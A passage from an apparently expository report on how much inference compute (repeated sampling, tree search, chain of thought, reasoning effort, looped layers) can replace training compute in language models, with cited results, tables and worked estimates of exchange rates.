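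Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported much larger savings in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. They paired small models with process reward models and tested them on MATH-500, which has 500 problems from MATH, and on AIME24, a harder 30-problem competition. The large model, Llama-3.1-405B, answered each problem once.

A 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 512 samples scored 72.2% on MATH-500, just ahead of the large model's 71.4%. It solved three problems on AIME24, compared with the large model's seven. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the large one on both tests, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and solving nine AIME24 problems.

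Liu and colleagues calculated that the 3-billion-parameter model took 1.62 × 10²³ FLOP to train, against 3.65 × 10²⁵ for the large one. That is 2.4 OOM less, and the smaller model apparently used less inference compute as well. But they did not count the verifiers, which had up to 72 billion parameters. The table below includes them, assuming that the verifier reads each generated token once and that its training compute can be scaled from the figure they give for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

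| Verifier included in the count | Training compute saved | Inference compute, relative to the 405B model | Exchange rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 225 times (2.4 OOM) | 0.7 times | below 0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 40 times (1.6 OOM) | 2.4 times | 0.2 |
| 72 billion parameters | 4.6 times (0.7 OOM) | 18 times | 1.9 |

Developers who already have a good verifier can reasonably ignore its training compute. Otherwise they have to count it, and with the largest verifier this removes most of the saving. A similar problem affects the paper's comparison of a 7-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that took about 79 times as much training compute. The small model was trained on 800,000 reasoning samples generated by DeepSeek-R1, so it could not have existed without the larger model.

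On MATH-500, sampling and search raised the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.0% to 66.2%, eliminating 54% of its errors. They raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 83.8% to 91.8%, eliminating 49% of its errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that strong models gain less, but much of the difference in percentage points comes from the larger model having less room to improve.

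The results were more discouraging on AIME24, the harder test. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose greatly as the budget grew, but the score after selection rose only moderately. Verifiers trained on one model's answers often worked poorly on another's, and search guided by some of them did worse than a majority vote.

### Search over written reasoning

Repeated sampling starts each answer from the beginning, while tree search lets a model build on promising partial answers, as a chess program does with moves.

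Tree of Thoughts is an early example of tree search. One of its original tests was the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13, then try 13 − 9 = 4 and finish with 6 × 4 = 24. If a partial solution looks hopeless, the program goes back and tries another.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a search in this game visits about 70 positions. At each one, the model writes a step and then rates it three times, which makes about 280 runs. Each run is shorter than a complete solution, so they estimate that the search uses more than 100 times as much compute as one ordinary chain of thought.

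LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is closer to the Monte Carlo tree search used in game programs. It estimates the value of each of the model's actions from the action's results and from the model's own rating and written reflections on earlier failures. It uses these estimates to choose which branch to explore next. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, LATS used about 80 times the inference compute of a direct answer.

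There are too few results to turn these figures into a firm exchange rate between training and inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson found that accuracy with Tree of Thoughts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of positions searched, but this describes only the effect of more inference compute. An exchange rate also requires results from models with different amounts of training, and Davidson and colleagues found too few of these to estimate even a compute-equivalent gain.

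The rough rate of 1.4 to 1.9 derived earlier for LATS comes from a single comparison, in which GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval. Part of that advantage comes from running the code, which gives LATS feedback that a larger model answering directly wouldn't have. Stroebl and colleagues also found that faulty programs can pass HumanEval's tests.

In controlled experiments, search doesn't consistently beat plain sampling. Snell and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and extends only those that the verifier rates highest. It beat choosing the best of N complete answers when the budget was small, but often fell behind as the budget approached 256 samples. On easy questions, more beam search lowered accuracy. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long, because the verifier gave such text high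 scores.

They also tried looking several steps ahead before rating a partial solution, as game-playing programs do. This generally did worst for a given amount of compute, probably because a more thorough search finds more partial solutions that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. Game-playing programs have less of this problem because the rules decide who has won.

The best method also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found that search helped small models more, while their 72-billion-parameter model did better by sampling complete answers. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared well-known methods on eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that none was best in every case. A general estimate of how much training compute tree search can replace would therefore mean little unless it were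 tied to a particular model, verifier and task difficulty.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Most of these problems with verifiers do not arise in formal mathematics. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so a wrong proof does not pass, however many attempts a model makes. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

When answers can be checked exactly, every increase in coverage gives the user more solved problems. Brown and colleagues had the two Llama models write Lean proofs for 130 competition problems, with 10,000 samples per problem. With enough samples, both models solved more problems than GPT-4o did with one attempt per problem.

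This result shows that a large amount of inference can be useful when an exact checker is available. It doesn't show how much training compute the samples replaced, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used to train GPT-4o. A machine-checked proof of a famous theorem would have the same limitation. To estimate the training compute replaced, someone would have to give the same problem to a more heavily trained model and measure how much less inference it needed. Even then, one success per model would be weak evidence about p, since either model might have been lucky.

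The comparison between the two Llama models avoids both difficulties, because their training compute is known and both were tested on the same 130 problems with the same checker.

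## Chain of thought and models trained to reason

Chain of thought puts extra compute into a single attempt, whereas repeated sampling spreads it over many separate ones. This matters because a language model normally passes each token through its layers once, in order. A model with 60 layers can do only 60 layers of computation in sequence to produce the next token, however hard the question is. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. After 200 tokens of working, the model may have run as many as 12,000 layers in sequence. A larger model usually has more layers, but not 200 times as many.

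Some of the benefit of extra tokens doesn't depend on consecutive steps. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes an experiment in which models had to answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, but with meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, placed before the answer. This filler gives a model more computation, but it carries no intermediate results back to the first layer, so it doesn't lengthen the chain of steps. It still raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Earlier experiments found no such effect in models released before 2024.

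Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 report for Epoch AI gave no figure for chain of thought, partly because data was scarce and partly because the technique didn't suit their method. They fitted curves to quantities that a user can raise gradually, such as the number of samples. With chain of thought, the user could only ask for written steps or not ask, which gave two points per model, too few to fit a curve. They did expect inference to replace more training compute on tasks with sequential reasoning than on most others, with 2 to 3 OOM of inference replacing about 2 OOM of training.

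### Gains from prompting alone

Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain for chain of thought using PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Google trained all three on the same amount of text, so the ratio of two models' sizes is also the ratio of their training compute.

| Task | What chain of thought outweighed | CEG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School word problems (GSM8K and MAWPS) | The step from 62 to 540 billion parameters | about 9 |
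| Judging statements about sport | A ninefold increase in size, for both smaller models | about 9 |
| Joining the last letters of the words in a name | The step from 8 to 540 billion parameters | above 67 |
| The same, with longer names than in the examples | The step from 62 to 540 billion parameters | above 9 |

Gains on the other mathematics and common-sense tests were smaller. Joining letters is close to an ideal case for chain of thought because it requires almost no knowledge, only a few steps in the right order. The smallest PaLM model wrote up to ten times as much text as it would have for a direct answer, but each token took a 67th of the compute that the largest model needs, so it used less compute than the largest model both in training and per answer. Enlarging the model is a poor way to improve at this task, and a rate of exchange between training and inference compute makes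 little sense here because neither has to increase to reduce the other.

The tenfold figure for inference comes from the worked examples in the prompts, where the reasoning was up to ten times as long as the answer. Many problems would need less.

Anthropic made the newer models on which Davidson and colleagues found gains of only 1.2 to 2. The gain was highest on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and lowest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. A lack of mathematical tasks can't fully explain the small gains, because the gain on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, was just 1.3. The estimates assume that Anthropic trained its models of 52 and 175 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, which seems likely but is not certain.

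### How the length of reasoning became adjustable

Prompting gets a model to write steps, but it doesn't teach the model which steps are useful. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka explains how developers taught this to DeepSeek-R1, one of the first reasoning models. A program checked the final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning in the expected format. Nothing graded the reasoning itself, but the model still learned to work through problems, notice mistakes and go back. It also wrote at length about simple questions, and users had no built-in way to switch the reasoning off.

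Alibaba's Qwen3 lets users turn reasoning on or off within a single model. Its developers trained the model on examples with reasoning and examples where the reasoning was empty. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model could then also answer from reasoning that stopped partway, which let users limit the number of reasoning tokens.

Developers later trained models directly to reason at different lengths. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, takes an effort level between 0 and 1, and its reinforcement learning penalized each token, more heavily at low effort. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 with different length penalties, then trained a single model to imitate them all. With NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, outside software can end the reasoning near a chosen limit and have the model write its answer.

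Users could thus increase the amount of chain of thought gradually, but it needs a minimum length to work. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on GSM8K with a token limit that covered both the reasoning and the answer. At 512 tokens, the model scored 98.3% when it answered directly and 60.0% when it reasoned first. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 98.3% answering directly and 88.3% with reasoning. The two tied at 2,048 tokens, where reasoning used about four times as much output, but that comparison covers only 40 problems. Below the minimum length, the extra inference compute spent on reasoning lowers the score, so it replaces no training compute.

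On a harder task, the minimum can be much higher. *Sanzaru* (2026) has teams of models cooperate on a simulated bomb that changes as they act. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens and 59.7% with no limit. With the 4,096-token limit, it ran out of time less often than without reasoning, but took more wrong actions. Testing only up to 4,096 tokens would have led to a large underestimate of the gain from further reasoning.

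The gains from extra reasoning also have an upper limit. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 levels off at moderate inference budgets. Accuracy rises more steeply on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. But extra reasoning does not enable a model to solve problems well beyond its ability.

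### Ho and Berg's estimate for o1

Ho and Berg, at Epoch AI, estimated the CEG of reasoning models by fitting an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. They found the training compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, then divided it by the training compute of GPT-4o, which o1 is probably based on.

Some invented scores show how this works. On a logistic S-curve, each OOM of training compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. Suppose the ordinary model scores 50% and would score 75% with ten times the compute, so its odds rise from 1 to 3. A reasoning model that scores 74% then has a CEG of about 9. If the ordinary model would score only 70% with ten times the compute, the same reasoning model has a CEG of about 17. Near the top of the curve, small differences in the reasoning model's score change the estimate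 even more. With the original slope, a score of 90% gives a CEG of 100, and a score of 95% gives a CEG of nearly 500.

The result for o1 on GPQA Diamond was roughly 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for two sets of mathematics problems and for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3. Their central estimate is about 10, which they think is plausibly a larger gain than the Transformer brought, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison depends on the baseline, since Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that the Transformer was 77 times as efficient as an LSTM.

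Ho and Berg call parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They could use few models from other companies. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates. Some models may also have seen the test questions during training.

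Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. OpenAI's newer models had better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all of the improvement to compute. This makes extra compute look more effective than it was, so matching o1 seems to require less of it.

### Training to reason and thinking for longer

A CEG of 10 for o1 includes the effects of both its reasoning training and the extra tokens it writes. Ho and Berg tried to separate the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works with or without "extended thinking". They assumed it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. This is plausible because Anthropic described the newer model as an upgrade of the older one.

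On a logarithmic scale, the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking was about half the gain to 3.7 Sonnet with it. A total CEG of 10 is then the product of a factor of about 3 from reasoning training and a factor of about 3 from extended thinking.

Extended thinking also made the output 10 to 20 times as long, which is 1 to 1.3 OOM more inference compute. A factor of 3 in training compute is about half an OOM, so replacing one OOM of training compute takes 2 to 2.6 OOM of inference compute. This exchange rate is calculated here and does not appear in Ho and Berg. It again uses the same small model as the baseline for inference. A compute-optimal model with three times the training compute would use nearly twice as much compute per token, and counting that lowers the rate to between 1.5 and 2.1.

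The accuracy of this rate depends on the factor of 3. The rate against the same small model would be 3.3 to 4.3 if extended thinking were worth a factor of 2, and 1.4 to 1.9 if it were worth a factor of 5. Ruiloba Portilla's later comparison across models gave 1.2 to 1.4, at the favourable end.

Ord interpreted the same data differently in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of its output length and drew a straight line through them. He measured how far 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line at its shorter output length. He attributed this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the improvement to longer output.

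| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer output | Share from longer output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether to count 3.7 Sonnet's longer output as training or inference. Even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and Berg counted everything that changed between the two models as training, though they noted the longer output as a source of doubt, while Ord counted it as inference.

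In Ord's figures for MATH level 5, the line rises 28 points as the output becomes 30 times as long, or about 19 points per OOM. At that rate, writing two to three times as much is worth 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training would raise training's share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, not far from Ho and Berg's half. The remaining difference is partly due to units, because Ord divides up percentage points and Ho and Berg divide up training compute.

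Ord's treatment is better for an exchange rate, which should count every extra token as inference. He points out that his line can't stay straight all the way to 100%, but training still had the smaller share with every S-curve he fitted. If 3.7 Sonnet also had improvements other than reasoning training, the true share of training would be even smaller.

Neither split shows what 3.5 Sonnet would have scored if made to write 30 times as much, and the extra text might have been rambling. Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by making longer outputs productive. The contributions of training and output length are therefore hard to separate, since the training helps much less without the extra tokens, which may themselves help little without the training. The rate of about 2 applies to a model that already has the training, so a developer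 who starts with an ordinary model has to pay for reinforcement learning first.

### Effort settings and larger models

By 2026, most leading models had several effort settings, so users could compare a small model at high effort with a larger one at low effort. Raschka does this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which has three sizes with five or six settings each. When he plots their scores against price, the curves overlap, and a smaller model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at low effort.

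Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) made the most extensive comparison using *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems that combine several kinds of reasoning but need little specialist knowledge. They ran 11 models at several settings and placed every combination of model and setting on one ability scale. The best and worst combinations are about three logits (units of log-odds) apart.

Moving from low to high reasoning effort added 0.92 logits for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.74 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. Gains of this size are comparable to the gap between two frontier models. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored about one logit lower with reasoning off than at medium effort. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from moving one step above high effort, well within the margin of error.

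These results support the idea that effort can replace some model size, but they don't show how much training compute it replaces, because companies haven't disclosed that figure for most of these models. The scale may also slightly overstate ability at the highest settings, because long runs sometimes fail and return nothing, and Patel and colleagues treat these cases as missing rather than wrong. Because of such failures, GPT-5.4 had a lower average score at its highest setting than at the next one down, although its estimated ability was higher. The average score is probably more useful to users because it counts these failures.

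Prices give a rough idea of whether the exchange is worthwhile, though they needn't follow compute closely. FutureSearch, a company that tests models on web research, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort scored 54.9%, the same as the larger Opus 4.5 at low effort, but cost 48% more and took 65% longer. At Anthropic's prices, the larger model was the better choice for this task.

### Tasks that gain little or nothing

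Some tasks hardly improve with more reasoning, so no amount of reasoning can replace training for them. On FutureSearch's set of more than 150 research tasks, which include finding datasets and checking facts, each of four leading models performed nearly the same at low and high effort.

| Model | Score, low effort | Score, high effort | Cost per task, low to high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 to $0.46 |
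| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 to $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 to $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 to $0.39 |

With so few tasks, a difference of a point or two could be chance, so GPT-5's apparent decline is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. FutureSearch thinks the hard part of research is finding and judging sources rather than deduction, and that most models use the extra effort to second-guess good findings.

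Ho and Berg saw barely any improvement on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI had also reported little gain from o1-preview on personal writing and editing. Ho and Berg tentatively suggest that developers can train reasoning most easily where a program can check the answer. They also suspect that weak handling of images lowers some scores. Both explanations have exceptions, since reasoning models did better on another image test and on one that requires creative, open-ended answers.

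Reasoning models do best on questions with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such questions. The share of real work that gains nothing could therefore be well above the tenth of benchmarks on which Ho and Berg found no gain.

The benefit for knowledge tasks is less clear. In the GIM results, going from medium to high effort added 0.26 logits on logical reasoning but only about half as much on world knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that both of its models did better on knowledge benchmarks at higher effort. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact it has learned or rule out wrong options.

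### Models that repeat their layers

A model can also perform more consecutive steps without writing anything by passing each token through the same block of layers several times. These "looped" models store fewer parameters than an ordinary model of the same depth, but each pass takes as much compute as a pass through new layers.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much the repetition adds. They trained 116 small models that ran a block of layers one, two, four or eight times, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which N becomes

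N_once + r^0.46 × N_rec

Here N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of passes. With an exponent of 1, each extra pass would help as much as adding new layers, and with an exponent of 0 it would not help at all. With 0.46, running a block four times helps as much as having 1.9 separate blocks.

A model with 410 million parameters and four passes therefore matches an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. By this measure, looping saves memory but uses about 1.7 times as much compute as the ordinary model it matches, both in training and per token.

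Better looped designs waste less compute. For example, adding several parallel channels between passes raised the exponent to 0.65. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) uses two passes because the second adds more than any later one. Loss may also be the wrong measure, since Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse on loss and factual knowledge but about as well or better on reasoning.

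Adding a loop to a finished model would be more useful as a substitute for training, because it would raise inference compute without changing the original training. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested this on Qwen models in *There Is No Free Loop*. Repeating m of a model's N layers multiplies the compute per token by (N + m)/N, which was 1.25 to 1.29 in their experiments. They compared each looped model with an unlooped copy given the same further training, then with the best use of the same inference compute without a loop.

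Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gained on both tests. It averaged 48.3% on two sets of mathematics problems, compared with 44.2% for its twin, and still led by about three points at equal inference compute. The loop brought no significant gain to the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The benchmarks were hard enough to show one, since on the harder ones the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points more than the 4-billion one.

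A much simpler change helped the smallest model more than the loop did. The model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Forcing it to stop reasoning and answer shortly before the limit raised the score of the version without a loop from 44% to 54%. When both versions had this rule, the loop still added 2.5 points at equal inference compute.

Models that learn to loop during their main training benefit from extra passes when they answer, but only within the range of passes used in that training. Sukthanker and Cameron also list existing models that were successfully converted to loop, each of which took tens of billions of tokens of further training. One example, *Closing the Loop*, converted a 1.7-billion-parameter model using 60 to 84 billion tokens. The converted model beat the same model given equal further training without looping, but did worse than a larger ordinary model.

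## Whether savings from several techniques add up

A developer can use several techniques at once, for instance by drawing many samples from a small, overtrained model. If the savings add up, two techniques that each save 1 OOM of training compute would together save 2 OOM, and six would save 6 OOM, a factor of a million.

The savings add up in this way only if the techniques work by different mechanisms, so that the second can still improve results after the first has been applied. Each technique must also help as much in combination as it does alone, and neither can be close to the point where it stops helping.

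### The measurement in Hex

Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 report for Epoch AI includes one direct test of whether savings add up, using Jones's data on Hex. The span from changing both the search and the balance between network size and training was close to the sum of the spans from changing each alone.

The claim fits Hex well. A smaller network reduces the compute for each run, while search changes the number of runs, so the mechanisms are different. The effects also seem roughly independent. The Elo formula that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted adds the effects of training and search, so searching ten times as many nodes adds the same number of Elo points to a weak network as to a strong one. Only the third condition fails, and only near perfect play, where the span of search falls to zero.

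A developer can usually save only part of a combined span. The span runs from a small, heavily trained network without search to a larger, lightly trained one with a lot of search, and most developers start somewhere in between. Villalobos and Atkinson place GPT-3, PaLM and Chinchilla near the middle. Those models used no overtraining or pruning, so their developers could not save training compute by giving these up, but adding search or chain of thought could still save some.

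Today's overtrained models have more room to save training compute. For Qwen3-8B, going back to the compute-optimal size would save 1 OOM of training compute but add 0.7 OOM of inference compute. Repeated sampling with a limited number of submissions would save about 1 OOM more of training compute and add 1.45 OOM of inference compute. If the savings add up, the developer saves 2 OOM of training compute and uses about 140 times as much compute per answer. But they may not add up fully, because going back to the compute-optimal size makes the model larger, while *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that the best model gets smaller as the number of samples grows.

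### Why the limit is 2 to 3 OOM

The four techniques that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted use only two mechanisms. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, and search and repeated sampling both run the model more often. Villalobos and Atkinson speculate that techniques with the same mechanism can't be combined effectively. Their pruning data make this plausible for overtraining and pruning, because pruning worked best on networks with more parameters than their training data warranted, and an overtrained model has fewer than its training data warrant.

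That leaves one technique from each pair. The largest spans in training compute are 1.2 OOM for overtraining and 1.6 OOM for search, which add up to 2.8 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson put the limit at 2 to 3 OOM because they think combining more than two techniques will usually be ineffective. They don't expect new techniques to raise it above 3 to 4 OOM unless those techniques behave differently from the known ones. Both limits are judgements, since Hex is the only case they measured.

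For tasks with cheap checking, the paper suggests that the combined span might be 6 OOM or more. It doesn't specify whether this refers to training or inference, but inference fits better with its estimate for sampling alone, which was that up to 6 OOM of inference could replace 3 to 4 OOM of training. The combined estimate also depends on the same doubtful extension of the AlphaCode curve.

### Cleaned data and majority voting

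Some combined gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey are far above 3 OOM. The largest come from Minerva, which combined majority voting with fine-tuning on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. Google had cleaned these papers while keeping the mathematical notation intact. The compute-equivalent gains in the table come from the survey, and the last column is calculated here from the logarithms of those gains. OCWCourses is a set of problems from university courses, and MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

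| Benchmark | CEG, cleaned data alone | CEG, cleaned data and voting | Share of the OOM due to data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 53% |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | 54% |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 | 65% |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | 90% |

More than half of the gain on every benchmark therefore comes from better data, which took about 10% more training compute and no extra inference compute. The rest comes from voting, whose effect varies widely between benchmarks. On MATH, voting multiplied the CEG by about 700, using at least 64 times the inference compute. On GSM8K, it multiplied the CEG by 1.2, using at least 16 times the inference compute.

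The shares are more reliable than the CEGs, because an error in the slope of the fitted line changes the OOM in both columns by the same proportion and so leaves the shares unchanged.

The Minerva results can't show whether the gains from cleaned data and voting add up. That would require testing plain PaLM, PaLM with cleaned data, PaLM with voting, and PaLM with both. The table has no result for voting alone, so we can't tell whether voting helps plain PaLM as much as it helps the model with cleaned data. Davidson and colleagues say that few studies report both individual and combined gains. They expect the combined gain to be much lower than the product, because otherwise the total would quickly become absurdly high. Ten techniques with a CEG of 5 each would be worth nearly 10 million times the training compute.

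Another large estimate in the survey depends on the assumption that gains multiply. Davidson and colleagues give InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, a combined CEG above 3,900 for human preference ratings. They multiplied a gain above 30 from one stage of fine-tuning by a gain above 130 from the next. There was no model 3,900 times as large as the smallest InstructGPT model to compare it with, because the largest GPT-3 model was only about 130 times its size.

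The AlphaCode results are more discouraging. Its developers added six improvements in sequence to a one-billion-parameter model, drawing 1,000 samples per problem at each step. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two changes to the fine-tuning raised it by 5.6 percentage points, and the other four together slightly lowered it. Most of these changes affected training, and some might have helped more in a different order, but adding up six separately measured gains would probably have overestimated the total.

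### Training can also make inference more useful

Economists call two inputs substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. An exchange rate describes how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute, but more training could still raise the return on inference.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) cites Villalobos and Atkinson for the claim that inference compute can "substitute for and multiply" training compute, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. Performance would then depend only on the product of the two, and the exchange rate would be exactly 1 over an unlimited span. This is a simplification, because the 2023 estimates have limited spans and mostly somewhat worse rates.

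Measurements on language models seem to disagree about whether training and sampling are complements. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K. For each number of samples k, they fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + G/C^a

where C is training compute and E, G and a depend on k. The exponent a rose from 0.12 with one sample to 0.375 with 10,000. An extra OOM of training therefore cuts the second term by 24% in the first case and by 58% in the second, so sampling appears to make training more valuable.

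The constant E also fell, from about 2 with one sample to zero by roughly 100 samples. Taken literally, an E of 2 means that single answers could never be right more than 14% of the time, however long the training. Qwen3-32B gets 98.3% on the same benchmark without reasoning, so this ceiling must come from the Pythia models or the fit, not the task.

However, the parallel coverage curves in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al.) suggest that the exchange rate is constant within a family of models.

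These two results are compatible. Suppose, as an invented example, that the success rate (pass@k) is x/(1 + x), where x is training compute times the number of samples, in suitable units. A model with a tenth of the training compute then always needs ten times the samples to reach the same success rate. Starting from x = 0.01, ten times the training compute raises success from 1% to 9% and cuts −log(pass@k) by 48%. Starting from x = 10, it raises success from 91% to 99% and cuts −log(pass@k) by 90%. The benefit of training, measured by this percentage cut, grows with the number of samples even though the exchange rate between training and samples stays constant. The Pythia result is therefore weak evidence that the exchange rate itself varies.

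### A model where training steepens the curve

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, describes a case simple enough to solve mathematically in which training does change the exchange rate. A fixed network turns each input into a list of features, and a final layer learns to predict a number from them. The correct number is partly random, and much noisier for some inputs than others. The model is trained on n examples, each with one noisy answer.

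At inference, the model's prediction stays fixed while the environment draws k new answers for the same input. The attempt succeeds if any of them falls close enough to the prediction. In practice a language model draws the answers and the target is fixed, but Levi argues that the reversal doesn't affect how quickly failures decline. For large k, the failure rate is approximately

P/k^b + Q/k^g

The exponent b depends on how many inputs are inherently very noisy, and training can't change it. The exponent g is inversely proportional to the model's own error. The smaller exponent determines how fast the failure rate falls once k is large. In a poorly trained model, g is smaller, so extra attempts reduce failures slowly. More training raises g until it passes b. After that, training can still lower the failure rate, but it can't make the rate fall faster with k.

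Suppose a model has g = 0.5 and more training halves its error, so g becomes 1. If P is negligible and Q is 1, the original model needs 10,000 attempts to get failures down to 1%, and the further-trained model needs 100. For a target of 0.1%, they need a million and 1,000. The original model therefore needs 100 times as many attempts for the easier target and 1,000 times as many for the harder one, so replacing training takes proportionally more attempts as the target gets stricter. The same is true of the AlphaCode fit. Parallel curves like those in *Large Language Monkeys* would fit only if every model in the family had already reached the limit b.

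Levi concludes that a developer should invest in training until the failure curve stops getting steeper, and then in more attempts. He found the predicted pattern in simulations and in two small experiments. One measured the difficulty of photographs by how much people disagreed when labelling them. In the other, a small language model learned from a larger one's solutions to between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K problems, and its failure curve steepened only up to a point.

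The model assumes perfect checking, covers only the training of a final layer, and measures training in examples rather than FLOP. Levi conjectures that the pattern extends to the main training of large models. He also notes that a stronger language model might make a task inherently easier, which would change the limit that the theory treats as fixed.

### Reasoning as a search for skills

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) starts from the reasoning process instead. It assumes that a task requires m skills in a certain order, and that at each step the model finds and correctly applies the next skill with probability r, which rises with training. It also assumes that a failed step only wastes tokens, and that a perfect judge picks the best branch or answer.

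A single set of equations can describe several techniques. Suppose each step succeeds with probability r. A chain of thought with T steps succeeds if at least m of them succeed. A tree with b branches tries b steps at once, so each round succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)^b, but a budget of T steps allows only T/b rounds. Repeated sampling divides the steps among separate chains and succeeds if at least one chain does. The table shows the equations' results for a task with three skills, r = 0.2 and a budget of 20 steps.

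| Use of the 20 steps | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| One chain of 20 steps | 79% |
| One tree, 5 rounds with 4 branches | 67% |
| Two separate trees, each 5 rounds with 2 branches | 44% |
| Four separate chains of 5 steps | 21% |

Combining sampling with tree search (third row) gives a result between those of the two techniques used separately. As Villalobos and Atkinson had guessed, the gains don't add up, because both techniques use the same budget of steps.

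A single chain does best here because it never loses progress. A tree can still do better on very long texts, where attention takes most of the compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues calculate that a tree with four branches can then produce twice as many tokens as a chain for the same compute. With 40 steps, the tree in the table would succeed 99% of the time. They also prove that, with a large enough budget, the chain is best when r is close to 1 and the tree is best when r is very small. If one early mistake ruined the whole chain, separate attempts would be better.

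The theory also implies that training and reasoning complement each other on hard skills. Suppose training raises r from 1% to 2% for a task that needs one skill. With a single step, success rises by one percentage point. With 50 steps, it rises from 39% to 64%. The benefit of training grows with the number of steps up to about 1/r, then shrinks because the weaker model also succeeds nearly every time. For skills that already succeed at least half the time in a single step, adding steps does not increase the benefit of training.

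Here too, complements can have a constant exchange rate. The weaker model needs about twice as many steps as the stronger model to reach any target, for example about 100 instead of 50. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues simulated a competition mathematics test and found that equal-performance curves were nearly straight on logarithmic axes, which means the exchange rate is nearly constant. They chose the parameters to resemble results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, so matching those results is not an independent test of the simulations.

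The straight lines can't continue forever, because a model that never learned a required skill will fail however many steps it takes. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues allow for a share of problems with no chance of success when they fit the sampling results from *Large Language Monkeys*. Levi's theory includes no unsolvable problems, but it predicts that the exchange rate gets worse as the target rises while the language model is undertrained. Comparing how many samples a small and a large model need at several targets would help distinguish the two theories.

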